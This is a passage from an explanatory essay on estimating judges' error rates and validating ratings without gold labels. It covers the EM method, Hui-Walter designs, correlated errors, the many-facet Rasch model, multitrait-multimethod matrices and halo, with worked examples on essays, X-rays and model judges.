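3. Use those error rates to calculate, for each case, the probability of each possible true label.
4. Go back to step 2, using the probabilities in place of the guesses, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this the EM algorithm, for expectation and maximisation. Dawid and Skene describe it as "slow but sure".

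Walter and Irwig provide data for trying the method. Three radiologists read chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs.

| Who reported thickening | Men |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,513 |
| Reader 1 only | 23 |
| Reader 2 only | 59 |
| Reader 3 only | 21 |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 12 |
| Readers 1 and 3 | 19 |
| Readers 2 and 3 | 11 |
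| All three | 34 |

At least two readers reported thickening in 76 men, so the first guess is that those 76 have it and the other 1,616 do not. If so, reader 1 missed 11 of the 76 (14.5 per cent) and raised a false alarm about 23 of the 1,616 (1.4 per cent). Reader 2 missed 25.0 per cent and raised false alarms about 3.7 per cent, while reader 3 missed 15.8 per cent and raised false alarms about 1.3 per cent.

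Only reader 1 reported thickening in 23 of the men. If a man has thickening, the chance that reader 1 sees it and the other two miss it is 0.855 × 0.250 × 0.158, or 0.034. Multiplying by the 4.5 per cent of men who have thickening gives 0.0015. If a man does not have it, the chance of the same three reports is 0.014 × 0.963 × 0.987, and multiplying by the 95.5 per cent who don't have it gives 0.0129. The probability that such a man has thickening is therefore 0.0015 / (0.0015 + 0.0129), or about 10 per cent. All 23 were classed as healthy under the majority vote, but in the next round they count as 2.4 men with thickening and 20.6 without. After this first update of all eight groups, reader 1's estimated miss rate rises from 14.5 to about 17 per cent.

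Walter and Irwig's final estimates are that about 5.4 per cent of the men have thickening, and that the three readers miss 23.5, 35.6 and 25.1 per cent of these cases. These miss rates are much higher than the majority vote implied, because the vote counts a man as free of thickening whenever two readers miss it. The final estimates also give the readers' reports different weights. A man whom only reader 1 reported has about a 27 per cent chance of thickening, against about 6 per cent for a man whom only reader 2 reported.

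The miss rates are very uncertain because only about 90 men seem to have the condition. Reader 1's miss rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the data are compatible with any value from about 1 to 46 per cent.

A related problem is that the method often estimates an error rate of exactly zero, as Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) point out in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. If an anaesthetist never happens to call a very sick patient fit, the method may estimate the chance of that error as zero, and a single "fit" from that anaesthetist then rules out serious illness whatever the other four say. Pullin and colleagues avoid this by starting from a mild assumption about every judge, roughly equivalent to having already seen the judge rate eight cases of each kind and get 60 per cent right.

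### How many judges it takes

For a yes-or-no label, each judge has two unknown error rates, one for misses and one for false alarms. The share of cases that are truly positive is also unknown, so three judges give seven unknowns. The table above has eight rows, but they must add up to 1,692, so it contains seven independent counts, which is just enough to estimate the unknowns. Two judges give five unknowns and only three independent counts, so infinitely many combinations of error rates fit equally well. One judge gives three unknowns and one independent count. Three judges are also the minimum when there are more than two labels, according to Walter and Irwig, but the number of unknowns grows quickly, with twelve error rates per judge on a four-point scale.

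People with only two judges often assume that one of them is always right, which can make the other look less accurate than it is. If the trusted judge is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and the new judge is perfect, the new judge will seem to be wrong in 10 per cent of cases. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) mentions a computer program for diagnosis whose errors looked worse than they were because researchers had taken a physician's diagnosis as correct.

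Hui and Walter's better solution uses two judges in two populations. Each population provides three independent counts, for six in total. If the judges' four error rates are the same in both populations, there are also six unknowns: those four rates and how common the condition is in each population. The condition must be more common in one population than in the other, or the second population adds nothing.

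Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer tine test, in 555 people from an American school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7 per cent of the first group and 71.7 per cent of the second had the disease, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4 per cent of cases and the tine test 3.1 per cent. Unusually, these estimated miss rates could be checked, because the researchers who collected the sanatorium data had also tried both tests on 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed. The Mantoux test had missed 3.0 per cent of those cases and the tine test 3.3 per cent.

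Even with enough counts, two answers fit the data equally well. If we call every sick person healthy and every healthy person sick, two good tests become two terrible ones, and the fit does not change. Hui and Walter therefore also assume that the established test is better than chance.

The assumption that error rates are the same in both populations is harder to defend. Walter and Irwig mention a study of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis whose author expected tests to miss fewer cases where the disease was common, because people there would have heavier infections. A college that used first-year and final-year essays as its two populations would have a similar problem, because a bad argument is easier to spot in a clumsy essay than in a fluent one.

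### When the judges share a mistake

All these calculations multiply the judges' error rates together, which is correct only if the errors are independent once we know the true label. This means that when one judge gets a sick patient wrong, the others are no more likely to get that patient wrong. Hui and Walter think this is reasonable for tests that work in different ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is more doubtful in their own example, because both tests look for a reaction on the skin of the arm.

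The assumption that judges make mistakes independently is often doubtful for human judges. Walter and Irwig note that some patients are borderline and hard for everyone, and that clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same people. The model then counts these shared mistakes as correct answers, so its estimated error rates are too low. They admit that reader 2 in the X-ray study may only look worse than readers 1 and 3 because those two make the same mistakes. The data can't settle this, because the model uses all seven counts to estimate its seven unknowns.

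We can see how far this can go in a simple case. Suppose three moderators label posts as hateful (+1) or harmless (−1), and each moderator is right equally often about both kinds. If we multiply two moderators' labels for a post, we get +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Let *a* be a moderator's accuracy minus their error rate, so that someone who is right 90 per cent of the time has an *a* of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If errors are independent, the average product of two moderators' labels is one's *a* times the other's. Suppose the averages are:

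- moderators 1 and 2: *a*₁*a*₂ = 0.48
- moderators 1 and 3: *a*₁*a*₃ = 0.56
- moderators 2 and 3: *a*₂*a*₃ = 0.42

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only moderator 1:

*a*₁² = (0.48 × 0.56) / 0.42 = 0.64

So *a*₁ is 0.8, which makes *a*₂ 0.6 and *a*₃ 0.7. The moderators' accuracies are 90, 80 and 85 per cent, which we worked out without seeing any correct labels.

Now suppose that all three moderators are reacting to swearing instead of hatefulness. They detect swearing with accuracies of 90, 80 and 85 per cent, and their errors are independent. Swearing matches hatefulness in 70 per cent of posts. The three averages are still 0.48, 0.56 and 0.42, so the model gives the same accuracies as before. But moderator 1 labels a post's hatefulness correctly only by judging the swearing correctly when it matches hatefulness, or by misjudging it when it doesn't. That happens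 in 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66 per cent of posts. The other two are right about 62 and 64 per cent of the time.

Hiring more moderators of the same kind makes this worse. With fifty of them, the model would assign a probability close to 1 to every label it chose, and 30 per cent of those labels would be wrong.

Suppose instead that the company hires a fourth moderator who judges posts by whether they are hateful and gets 90 per cent of them right. Her labels match the swearing in only 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 of posts, the same 66 per cent, so the model estimates her accuracy at 66 per cent and ranks her last, although she is by far the best of the four. Walter and Irwig warn that an observer can seem less skilled only because the others' errors are correlated.

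Four judges provide some protection because they produce 15 independent counts for nine unknowns, so researchers can test whether the model fits. The test would catch a panel where two moderators look for swearing and two look for hatefulness, but not the panel just described or one where everybody looks for swearing, because the model fits the last two perfectly. Walter and Irwig add that the test may have low power, and that a bad fit can have other causes, such as judges who improve as they go along.

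These models therefore recover whatever the judges share. That may be the truth, but it may also be a cue they all rely on, a habit from training or a common misreading of the instructions, which Harvey and colleagues list among the reasons annotators can agree and still be wrong. The best protection is probably to choose judges who would make errors for different reasons, as an X-ray and a blood test do. Three teachers from the same department are a poor choice, and a model judge may not be much better if it learned to grade essays from such teachers' marks.

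### Harsh judges and different groups

For scores, it is wasteful to estimate a separate rate for every possible mistake, because most of the trouble is that some judges are stricter than others. In the late 1980s, John Michael Linacre extended the Rasch model, which compares a person's ability with the difficulty of a task, to include the judge. The result is the many-facet Rasch model. It puts four things on one scale:

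ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = quality − difficulty − severity − thresholdₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a judge gives a case *k* points on a criterion, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of one point fewer. Each case, such as an essay, has a quality. Each criterion has a difficulty, because it may be harder to score well on argument than on grammar, and each judge has a severity. The threshold is how hard it is to get from *k* − 1 points to *k*, which allows for scales where teachers give plenty of 2s and hardly any 3s.

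Suppose teachers mark essays from 0 to 3 on a criterion with a difficulty of 0 and thresholds of −1, 0 and 1, and an essay has a quality of 1. For a lenient teacher with a severity of −0.5, the logarithm of the odds of a 3 rather than a 2 is 1 − 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so a 3 is about 1.6 times as likely as a 2. For a harsh teacher with a severity of 0.5, the logarithm is −0.5, so a 3 is about 0.6 times as likely as a 2. The essay would average 2.48 from the lenient teacher and 1.88 from the harsh one. An essay that averaged 1.88 from the lenient teacher would have a quality of 0, one unit lower. The model would therefore rank the essay marked by the harsh teacher higher, even though both essays have the same average mark.

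Subtracting 0.6 from every mark the lenient teacher gives would be a cruder correction, because the two teachers' marks differ less for the best essays. Neither teacher can give more than 3, so an outstanding essay with a quality of 4 would average 2.97 from the lenient teacher and 2.92 from the other.

The model estimates each teacher's severity from essays that several teachers mark. If each teacher marks a separate pile, low marks could mean a harsh teacher or a weak pile, and no calculation can separate the two unless the college assigned the essays at random. Teachers do not all need to mark the same essays, but overlapping piles have to connect them. For example, teachers A and B might share some essays, and B and C might share others.

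The model also assumes that a teacher is equally severe with everyone, which researchers can check in two ways. One is to compare each mark with the mark the model predicts. If a teacher gives a 0 where the model predicts 2.9, the college should look at that essay, and if this happens often, at that teacher. The other is to estimate a teacher's severity separately for different groups of students. Suppose one teacher's severity is 0.2 for native speakers of English and 0.9 for other students, with a standard error of 0.2 on the difference. The difference of 0.7 is 3.5 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be chance. That teacher is harsher than the rest of the panel towards people writing in a second language.

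The same comparison works for criteria, and it is another form of the invariance tests that psychologists apply to questionnaires. Here are some invented difficulties, which the model sets to average zero in each group:

| Criterion | Native speakers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Structure | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Grammar | −0.3 | 0.5 |

Grammar looks 0.8 harder for the second-language writers, and argument and structure each look 0.4 easier. But because each column has to average zero, the same figures would appear if grammar were 1.2 harder and nothing else differed, or if argument and structure were each 1.2 easier and grammar were the same. Somebody has to decide which criteria to treat as fixed. The gap also doesn't prove that the marking is unfair, since second-language writers may well make more grammatical mistakes than native speakers who argue equally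 well. Whether the total is fair to second-language writers depends on whether the college counts grammar as part of good writing.

All these comparisons are relative to the rest of the panel. If every teacher were 0.7 harsher towards second-language writers on every criterion, the model's estimates for those students' essays would be 0.7 too low, and neither check would detect the bias.

### When more than one answer is right

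So far, each case has had one correct label or one level of quality. Pullin and colleagues say that their software estimates the true category to the extent that a meaningful one exists, but it can't be used to determine whether one does. Given readers' votes on whether a poem is moving, it would produce a "true" label for the poem and an error rate for every reader who disagreed. This seems wrong, but that doesn't mean every answer is acceptable. Harvey and colleagues observe that if someone labels a photograph of a tree as a strawberry, we know the label is wrong even if we can't name the tree.

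*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to understand disagreement between judges. In the first, each case has a single true label, and judges miss it because the case is hard, because of their own lasting habits, or because of passing lapses such as tiredness. In the second, each judge also has their own true label, which combines a common interpretation with a stable personal difference. On this view, a judge who always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive is not making a mistake, even if a colleague never does. She is in error only when her label departs from her own standard.

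To see which description fits a real task, Chew and colleagues used an existing dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four people decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and wrote down why. Two months later, the same four people reviewed everyone's labels and explanations without knowing who had written them, and accepted or rejected each one.

Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus label. By this definition, errors depended more on the sentence pair than on the annotator. The standard deviation, on the model's logarithmic scale, was 0.74 between sentence pairs and 0.30 between annotators. Ambiguous pairs had about nine times the odds of an error, but this figure is partly circular because the researchers used the same annotations to identify the ambiguous pairs.

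When they defined an error as rejecting one's own earlier label, the pattern reversed. The standard deviation was 0.05 between sentence pairs and 1.19 between people, though the second figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only four people. The odds of rejecting one's own label were also about a third lower for ambiguous pairs, so people apparently had settled readings of the sentences they disagreed about.

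The test for one shared truth then asks what explains whether a reviewer accepts a label. If there is one truth and some cases are hard, all the reviewers should tend to reject labels for the same cases. If there are individual truths, acceptance should depend on the people, and particularly on who is reviewing whom. For example, A and B might accept each other's labels but reject those of C and D. Chew and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in 7,710 reviews came from each source:

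| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| How strict the reviewer is | 1.16 |
| The sentence pair | 0.94 |
| The combination of reviewer and author | 0.23 |
| Who wrote the label | 0.02 |

They conclude that individual truths describe this task better, but the evidence is mixed. The variance from particular combinations of people most directly reflects shared interpretations, and at 0.23 it is a quarter of the variance between sentence pairs. Some of it may also come from people agreeing with themselves, because the combinations include people reviewing their own labels. The largest source of variance is strictness, and a stricter reviewer may have the same idea of the truth as others but a higher standard of proof. The typical chance of acceptance was also about 90 per cent, so there was not much disagreement to explain.

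Chew and colleagues say that two people may accept each other's labels because they share a shortcut, such as paying too much attention to words that appear in both sentences, or because they learned from the same examples. They call the result evidence towards individual truths, but not proof. This is the same problem as in the swearing example, except that here the cue would make only some of the judges agree.

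If the right answer differs from judge to judge, as when readers prefer different summaries, it makes more sense to record the distribution of labels than to pay for a consensus.

The spread of labels can be misleading if judges have to choose one answer when they would accept more than one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects checks on model judges. Suppose 100 readers have to call a comment toxic or not toxic, and 40 choose "toxic". If none of the other 60 thinks "toxic" is a reasonable answer, 40 per cent of readers accept it. If 30 per cent of those 60 think either answer is reasonable, 18 more readers accept it, making 58 per cent. The recorded votes are the same in both cases, but a website that removes comments when at least half of readers accept "toxic" as a reasonable answer should keep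 the comment in the first case and remove it in the second.

Forced choices can also create disagreement. If a reader picks "not toxic" and a model judge picks "toxic", they count as disagreeing about the comment even if both would have accepted either answer.

Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks. They had several commercial language models rate the same material twice, once choosing a single answer and once giving every answer they judged reasonable. The models broke ties very differently. When a model rated a summary as not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted the positive answer ranged from 0.10 to 0.53, depending on the model. The model whose single answers best matched people's was therefore often not the best one to use. For fluency, choosing a model this way added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.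 The models are now old, but newer ones also have to break ties when only one answer is allowed.

The simplest remedy is to add a clearly defined "maybe" option. Where that isn't possible, the researchers recommend asking for every reasonable answer and comparing the full sets, which picked better models than any comparison of forced choices. Existing forced choices can still be used, since collecting both kinds of rating for only 100 cases did almost as well by showing how the judges break ties. Without those ratings, comparing the full distribution of people's votes with the model's is better than comparing majority votes.

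The main weakness of the study is that nobody asked the human judges which answers they found reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues had only people's forced choices, so they assumed a range of tie-breaking habits, based on what they had seen in the models, and assumed the habit was the same for every case in a task. Forced choices did worst when people would often have accepted a second answer, and we don't know how often real panels would. A college could find out with fairly little work by having its teachers mark a hundred essays and note any other mark they would have accepted for each.

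## Comparing the scores with other measures

Three moderators who all react to swearing can look like good judges of hatefulness if the company only compares their labels with one another, because the labels will tend to agree. To detect the problem, the company needs a second measure that swearing doesn't affect in the same way. Psychometricians apply this idea more generally by predicting which other measures a score should agree with and which it should not, and then checking.

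### Predictions that could turn out wrong

Take Cronbach and Meehl's test that correlates 0.50 with sweaty palms after a failed exam, and suppose its developer says that it measures proneness to anxiety. A sceptic says that it measures academic ambition, because ambitious students would also be upset about the exam. Both explanations fit the correlation, so the developer needs evidence on which they differ. Cronbach and Meehl imagine these results:

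- The test correlates 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their fraternity brothers, and 0.68 with the Taylor Anxiety scale, an existing questionnaire.
- It correlates 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair the students' thinking.
- Students whose palms sweat over failing psychology also tend to sweat over failing mathematics, with a correlation of 0.60.
- The test hardly correlates at all with social class, career aims or values.

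Ambition doesn't explain why high scorers think badly after an electric shock. The lack of any correlation between the scores and career aims or values is more direct evidence against it, because ambitious students would presumably differ from others in both. Cronbach and Meehl therefore consider it fairly safe to reject ambition as an explanation of the scores. A correlation near zero is useful evidence if the rival explanation predicted a larger one.

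These predictions come from the network of laws that Cronbach and Meehl think gives a construct its meaning. Some laws connect the construct with observations, such as "anxious people sweat more when threatened", while others connect constructs with one another or observations with one another. At least some must involve observations, or no result could contradict the theory. Varied predictions provide stronger evidence, so a second questionnaire about worrying would add little support for the Taylor scale, but the results with electric shocks add a lot.

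The college can use the same reasoning to test whether its essay scores reflect diligence. Diligent students presumably hand in their work on time. If the scores correlate about as strongly with punctuality as with paragraph repair, they may reflect diligence. If they hardly correlate with punctuality, diligence is a much less likely explanation for the scores.

A correlation can also be too high. Cronbach and Meehl note that developers of intelligence tests choose questions partly because older children do better on them, but that a question correlating 0.95 with age among primary-school children would be suspect. Some younger children should still do better than some older ones.

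### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) gave researchers a systematic way to make these comparisons. It assumes that every score reflects both a trait, the paper's word for the construct, and the method used to measure it. When classmates rate a child's honesty, the ratings depend partly on the child's honesty and partly on whatever affects classmates' ratings of anything, such as the child's popularity. Variation from this second source is called method variance.

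With one trait or one method, researchers can't separate the two. Campbell and Fiske therefore measure at least two traits by at least two methods and correlate every score with every other. This is part of their invented example:

| | A, method 1 | B, method 1 | A, method 2 | B, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, method 1** | (0.89) | | | |
| **B, method 1** | 0.51 | (0.89) | | |
| **A, method 2** | 0.57 | 0.22 | (0.93) | |
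| **B, method 2** | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | (0.94) |

A could be the quality of an essay's argument, B its style, method 1 a panel of teachers and method 2 a panel of journalists. The figures in brackets are reliabilities. The top left and bottom right blocks each come from a single method. Argument and style correlate 0.51 in the teachers' ratings and 0.68 in the journalists'. The bottom left block compares the two methods. The two figures of 0.57 on its diagonal, which Campbell and Fiske call the validity diagonal, show how well the panels agree about the same trait. The two figures of 0.22 are correlations between one panel's ratings of argument and the other's ratings of style.

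Campbell and Fiske look for four things:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero, as they do here at 0.57. This is convergent evidence.
2. They should correlate more strongly than measures that share neither trait nor method. Here 0.57 is comfortably higher than 0.22. Campbell and Fiske say this seems too obvious to need stating, but that published measures frequently fail it.
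3. They should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits by the same method. The teachers just pass, with 0.57 against 0.51. The journalists fail, because 0.57 is lower than 0.68.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the method. Checking this takes at least three traits. In the full example, A and B are more closely related to each other than to a third trait, C, within each method and between methods.

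The last three requirements concern discriminant evidence, which shows that a measure differs from measures of other things. The matrix also gives a rough idea of method variance. Argument and style correlate 0.22 when different panels rate them and 0.51 when the teachers rate both. If the measures are about equally reliable, the difference comes from having the same people rate both.

Campbell and Fiske see reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between two attempts that use methods as different as possible. When two teachers from the same department agree about an essay, their agreement is close to the reliability end.

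### Courteous and honest children

One of the earliest real examples comes from a 1934 book by Truman Kelley and A. C. Krey. Schoolchildren rated their classmates on several traits, and the researchers also tried to measure the traits with a word-association test. Campbell and Fiske reprint the four traits with the best results out of eight:

| Trait | Reliability of classmates' ratings | Reliability of association test | Correlation between the two |
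|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Honesty | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Poise | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| School drive | 0.89 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The ratings are quite reliable, but reliability alone does not show that they measure the intended traits. Ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate 0.74, nearly as strongly as their reliabilities allow, so the children hardly distinguished the two. The ratings are also almost unrelated to scores on the association test. Classmates' ratings of poise correlate 0.16 with the test's score for honesty, and only 0.10 with its score for poise.

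A weak correlation between two measures meant to capture the same trait doesn't show which measure is at fault. Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities: neither method measures the trait, only one of them does, or there is no single trait to measure. For example, children may be polite to teachers and rude to one another, in which case "courtesy" covers two traits.

A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with measures of something else. In 1936 R. L. Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence with parts on remembering names and faces, recognising people's states of mind, and sense of humour. Scores on these three parts correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with one another, and between 0.29 and 0.40 with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness that used different kinds of task. The parts were no more closely related to one another than to general mental ability, so there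 was little reason to believe that they measured a separate social intelligence.

Campbell and Fiske also give a more encouraging example, in which 124 first-year students of clinical psychology rated themselves on 22 traits. The staff and three teammates who had lived with each student for six days rated the student on the same traits. For 13 traits, the ratings agreed clearly better than chance in all three comparisons between sources. Students' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated 0.46 with their teammates' ratings of it, but slightly more strongly, at 0.48, with their teammates' ratings of how talkative they were.

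### Allowing for unreliability

The association test was very unreliable, so noise may have hidden a stronger relationship. Dividing the observed correlation by its ceiling, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, allows for this. For courtesy, it gives:

0.13 / √(0.82 × 0.28) = 0.27

The corrected figures for the four traits run from 0.18 to 0.28, so noise doesn't explain why the methods disagree. The same correction raises the correlation between classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty from 0.74 to 0.91.

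The correction can mislead because its result depends on which estimate of reliability the college uses. With a reliability of 0.80 for the essay scores, their correlation with grades rose from 0.45 to about 0.60. If the college estimates reliability by having the same teachers mark the essays twice and gets 0.90, the correlation with grades rises only to 0.57. If it instead uses the correlation between different teachers' marks and gets 0.50, the correlation with grades rises to 0.76. Before choosing an estimate, the college has to decide whether a teacher's lasting personal taste counts as error.

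The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. Suppose a teacher marks argument and style in one sitting, both with a reliability of 0.60, and the marks correlate 0.65. The corrected correlation is 0.65 / 0.60, or about 1.08, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. A good mood that raised both marks would produce a result like this, because it adds to their correlation but is treated as error when each reliability is estimated.

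Even a sound correction estimates the correlation between error-free scores, which nobody has. A headteacher who used the association test to choose courteous pupils would be relying on scores that correlate 0.13 with classmates' opinions of them, whatever the corrected figure.

### Halo

Ratings of different qualities often agree because the judge's overall impression affects all of them. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Campbell and Fiske treat it as a kind of method variance. E. L. Thorndike described it in 1920 after finding a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices, which he thought unreasonably high.

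Thorndike had to rely on common sense about how closely the two ought to be related. Measuring the same traits by a second method provides better evidence. In a 1956 study of 166 people, peers' ratings of intelligence and effort correlated 0.66, but objective measures of the two correlated only 0.10. The ratings of intelligence correlated 0.46 with both measured intelligence and measured effort. Perhaps the raters assumed that people who worked hard were clever.

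*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how hard it is to compare halo across judges. Halo occurs when a judge's overall impression of an essay affects its marks on separate criteria. Twelve model judges marked 977 Portuguese essays on five criteria. Their marks for different criteria correlated between 0.48 and 0.79, but some correlation is expected because students who are good at one aspect of writing are often good at others. Sunkavalli therefore compared each mark with the one that a many-facet Rasch model predicted, and correlated the differences across criteria. These differences correlate if a judge who marks an essay above the prediction on grammar also tends to do so on argument. The average correlation for the model judges was 0.26.

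For trained people marking two sets of English essays, the same statistic was 0.07 or less on one set and 0.26 on the other. The models therefore seemed to have somewhat more halo than people, but the two groups had marked different essays on different criteria. When Sunkavalli had models mark the same English essays as the people, on the same criteria, and analysed everyone together, the people showed more halo. On one set, the models' median was 0.19 and the two people's values were 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the models' median was 0.37 and the two people's values were 0.53 and 0.59.

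The human marks hadn't changed, but their halo figures rose a lot because the analysis now included the models. Sunkavalli concludes that halo figures from studies with different judges or criteria are not comparable, and leaves open whether models or people are worse.

Asking six cheaper models to score the five criteria in separate requests, instead of all at once, cut the median figure from 0.31 to 0.16. A college could do something similar by having some teachers mark every essay for argument and others mark every essay for style. This should reduce halo, but the college would still need a second method to show that the separate marks were more valid.

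### Building a matrix for a rating task

For the college, a simple matrix might use argument and style as the traits. In the first method, English teachers rate each essay's argument and style from 1 to 10. In the second, readers from other departments see pairs of essays and choose the one with the better argument, or the better style, and each essay's score is the share of comparisons it wins. The methods use different people as well as different formats, because if the same teachers did both, their prejudices would carry over and make the methods appear to converge.

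Campbell and Fiske recommend including at least two traits that should be unrelated, because the correlations between them show what the methods have in common. The college might add the neatness of the handwriting, and give the other readers typed copies when they judge argument and style. Researchers also need to include traits closely related to the one they are measuring. Social poise is easy to distinguish from a taste for art, but it should also differ from leadership. Convergence between two clearly different methods is enough for Campbell and Fiske, but discriminant evidence is never complete, because there is always another trait that the scores might reflect.

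Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, made a matrix from SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, treating its three experts as methods and the four qualities they rated as traits. Different experts' ratings correlated between 0.69 and 0.81 for coherence and between 0.72 and 0.79 for relevance. But each expert's ratings of coherence correlated almost as strongly with the same expert's ratings of relevance, between 0.65 and 0.71, so the experts hardly separated the two. Xiao and colleagues suggest revising the definitions, the instructions to judges, or the choice of summaries.

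Their matrix seems to support the fluency ratings less well than they suggest. The first expert's fluency ratings correlated 0.53 and 0.63 with the other experts' fluency ratings, but 0.74 and 0.72 with their relevance ratings. Campbell and Fiske thought it almost too obvious to state that different raters' scores for the same quality should correlate more highly than their scores for different qualities, and the first expert's fluency ratings fail even this requirement. There were only 17 summarising systems to compare, so the exact figures are uncertain.

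Having three experts rate on the same scale gives three very similar methods of measurement. Using SummEval's crowdworkers is a more distinct method, but their ratings are almost unrelated to the experts', so the two methods don't converge.

Model judges can also fail to separate qualities. Xiao and colleagues tested G-Eval, which used GPT-4 to score each quality with separate instructions. Its coherence score correlated 0.65 with the experts' ratings of coherence, but 0.75 with their ratings of fluency and of relevance. An older program, SummaQA, responded only to consistency with the article, so Xiao and colleagues consider it the better measure of consistency, although G-Eval correlated slightly more strongly with the experts' ratings. GPT-4 is long out of date, but researchers still need a matrix to find out whether newer models separate the qualities better.

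Many researchers report only one figure from what would be the validity diagonal. *MMTutorBench* (2025) uses a model judge to score how well AI systems tutor students in mathematics. The judge's scores correlated 0.725 with experts' scores, "thus confirming its validity". The correlation is encouraging, but a judge that rewarded clear prose could achieve it if the systems that write clearly also tend to tutor well. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), four models gave an overall judgement of the empathy in 50 conversations without seeing the rating guide, and their average correlated 0.748 with scores from the detailed guide. The paper takes this as evidence that the guide captures more than the original judge's stylistic preferences. It is some evidence, because three of the four models came from other companies. But the check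 covers only one quality, and all the raters might give higher scores to long, warm replies. Scoring a second quality, such as the accuracy of the advice, would help to show whether they do.

When a score measures an attribute of the system itself, it can also be compared with the system's behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares a new personality questionnaire for language models with the Big Five Inventory. Both questionnaires depend on what a model reports about itself, so the study also used ratings of 2,500 replies to prompts meant to bring out the traits. Model judges rated all the replies, and people rated 300 of them. The study found a gap between what the models reported and how they behaved, which comparing the two questionnaires could not have revealed.

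A matrix of correlations still doesn't show whether some judges mark more strictly than others. The marks from Sunkavalli's 12 model judges all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with human marks for the Portuguese essays, but the judges' average marks differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

### Splitting scores into trait and method

Campbell and Fiske read their matrices by eye. Researchers now usually fit a factor model, in which each score is a sum of three unrelated parts:

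score = *a* × trait + *b* × method + noise

In standard units, *a*² is the share of the variance that comes from the trait and *b*² the share that comes from the method. Measures of the same trait by different methods share only the trait, so if both methods in the invented matrix reflect their traits equally well, *a*² is 0.57. The correlation between the traits is then 0.22 / 0.57, or about 0.39. Two traits measured by method 1 correlate at 0.51, of which the traits account for 0.22, so *b*² is 0.29. The remaining 14 per cent of the variance is noise, close to the 11 per cent implied by the reliability of 0.89.

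But for method 2, *b*² would be 0.68 − 0.22, or 0.46, and the two shares would add up to more than 100 per cent, so method 2 must reflect the traits less well than method 1 does. In general, the agreement between two methods doesn't show how good each of them is. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, says that if people's ratings of themselves correlate at 0.4 with their friends' ratings, each set of ratings could have 40 per cent valid variance, or one could have 100 per cent and the other 16.

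For this reason, Schimmack considers three independent methods the minimum. One of his examples uses ratings of children by their mothers, fathers and teachers, from a study of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). For whether the child listens, mothers and fathers correlated 0.558, mothers and teachers 0.450, and fathers and teachers 0.436. If the three share nothing except the child's listening, the calculation that worked for the three moderators works here:

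mothers' valid share = (0.558 × 0.450) / 0.436 = 0.58

The fathers' share is 0.54 and the teachers' is 0.35. But parents live together and talk about their children, so their ratings probably have more in common than the child's listening alone would explain. That would make both parents' figures too high and the teachers' too low.

The same data show why discriminant evidence needs several methods. The raters also judged whether the child was organised. Two raters' answers correlate at 0.42 on average when the question is the same and at 0.40 when the questions differ. After removing the raters' errors, Schimmack's model estimates a correlation of 0.99 between listening and being organised, so a clinician who counts them as two separate symptoms is counting the same thing twice.

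A factor model does not establish what its factors mean. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that examined each subject with questions in words and questions in pictures, giving four scores. Philip Vernon estimated that 61 per cent of the systematic variance came from something all four scores had in common, 21.5 per cent from the form of the questions and 11.5 per cent from the subject. The common part might be workshop experience, which the test should measure, or familiarity with multiple-choice tests, since both forms were multiple choice. Campbell and Fiske say that only more varied methods and traits could settle this.

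A factor model can fit well even when the traits are hard to tell apart. Xiao and colleagues found that a model with four separate qualities fitted the SummEval experts' ratings very well, but the estimated correlation between coherence and relevance was high. Researchers who report only the fit would miss this correlation.

### Later outcomes

Another independent method is to compare scores with what people do later. E. K. Strong's test of vocational interests compares people's interests with those of men already happy in each occupation. Most students with high scores for engineering were in engineering careers 19 years later. Cronbach and Meehl say that this supports the engineering score and gives a little support to the test's other scores, which rest on the same theory. The support for the other scores is limited because interest in engineering may settle earlier than interest in art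 or management.

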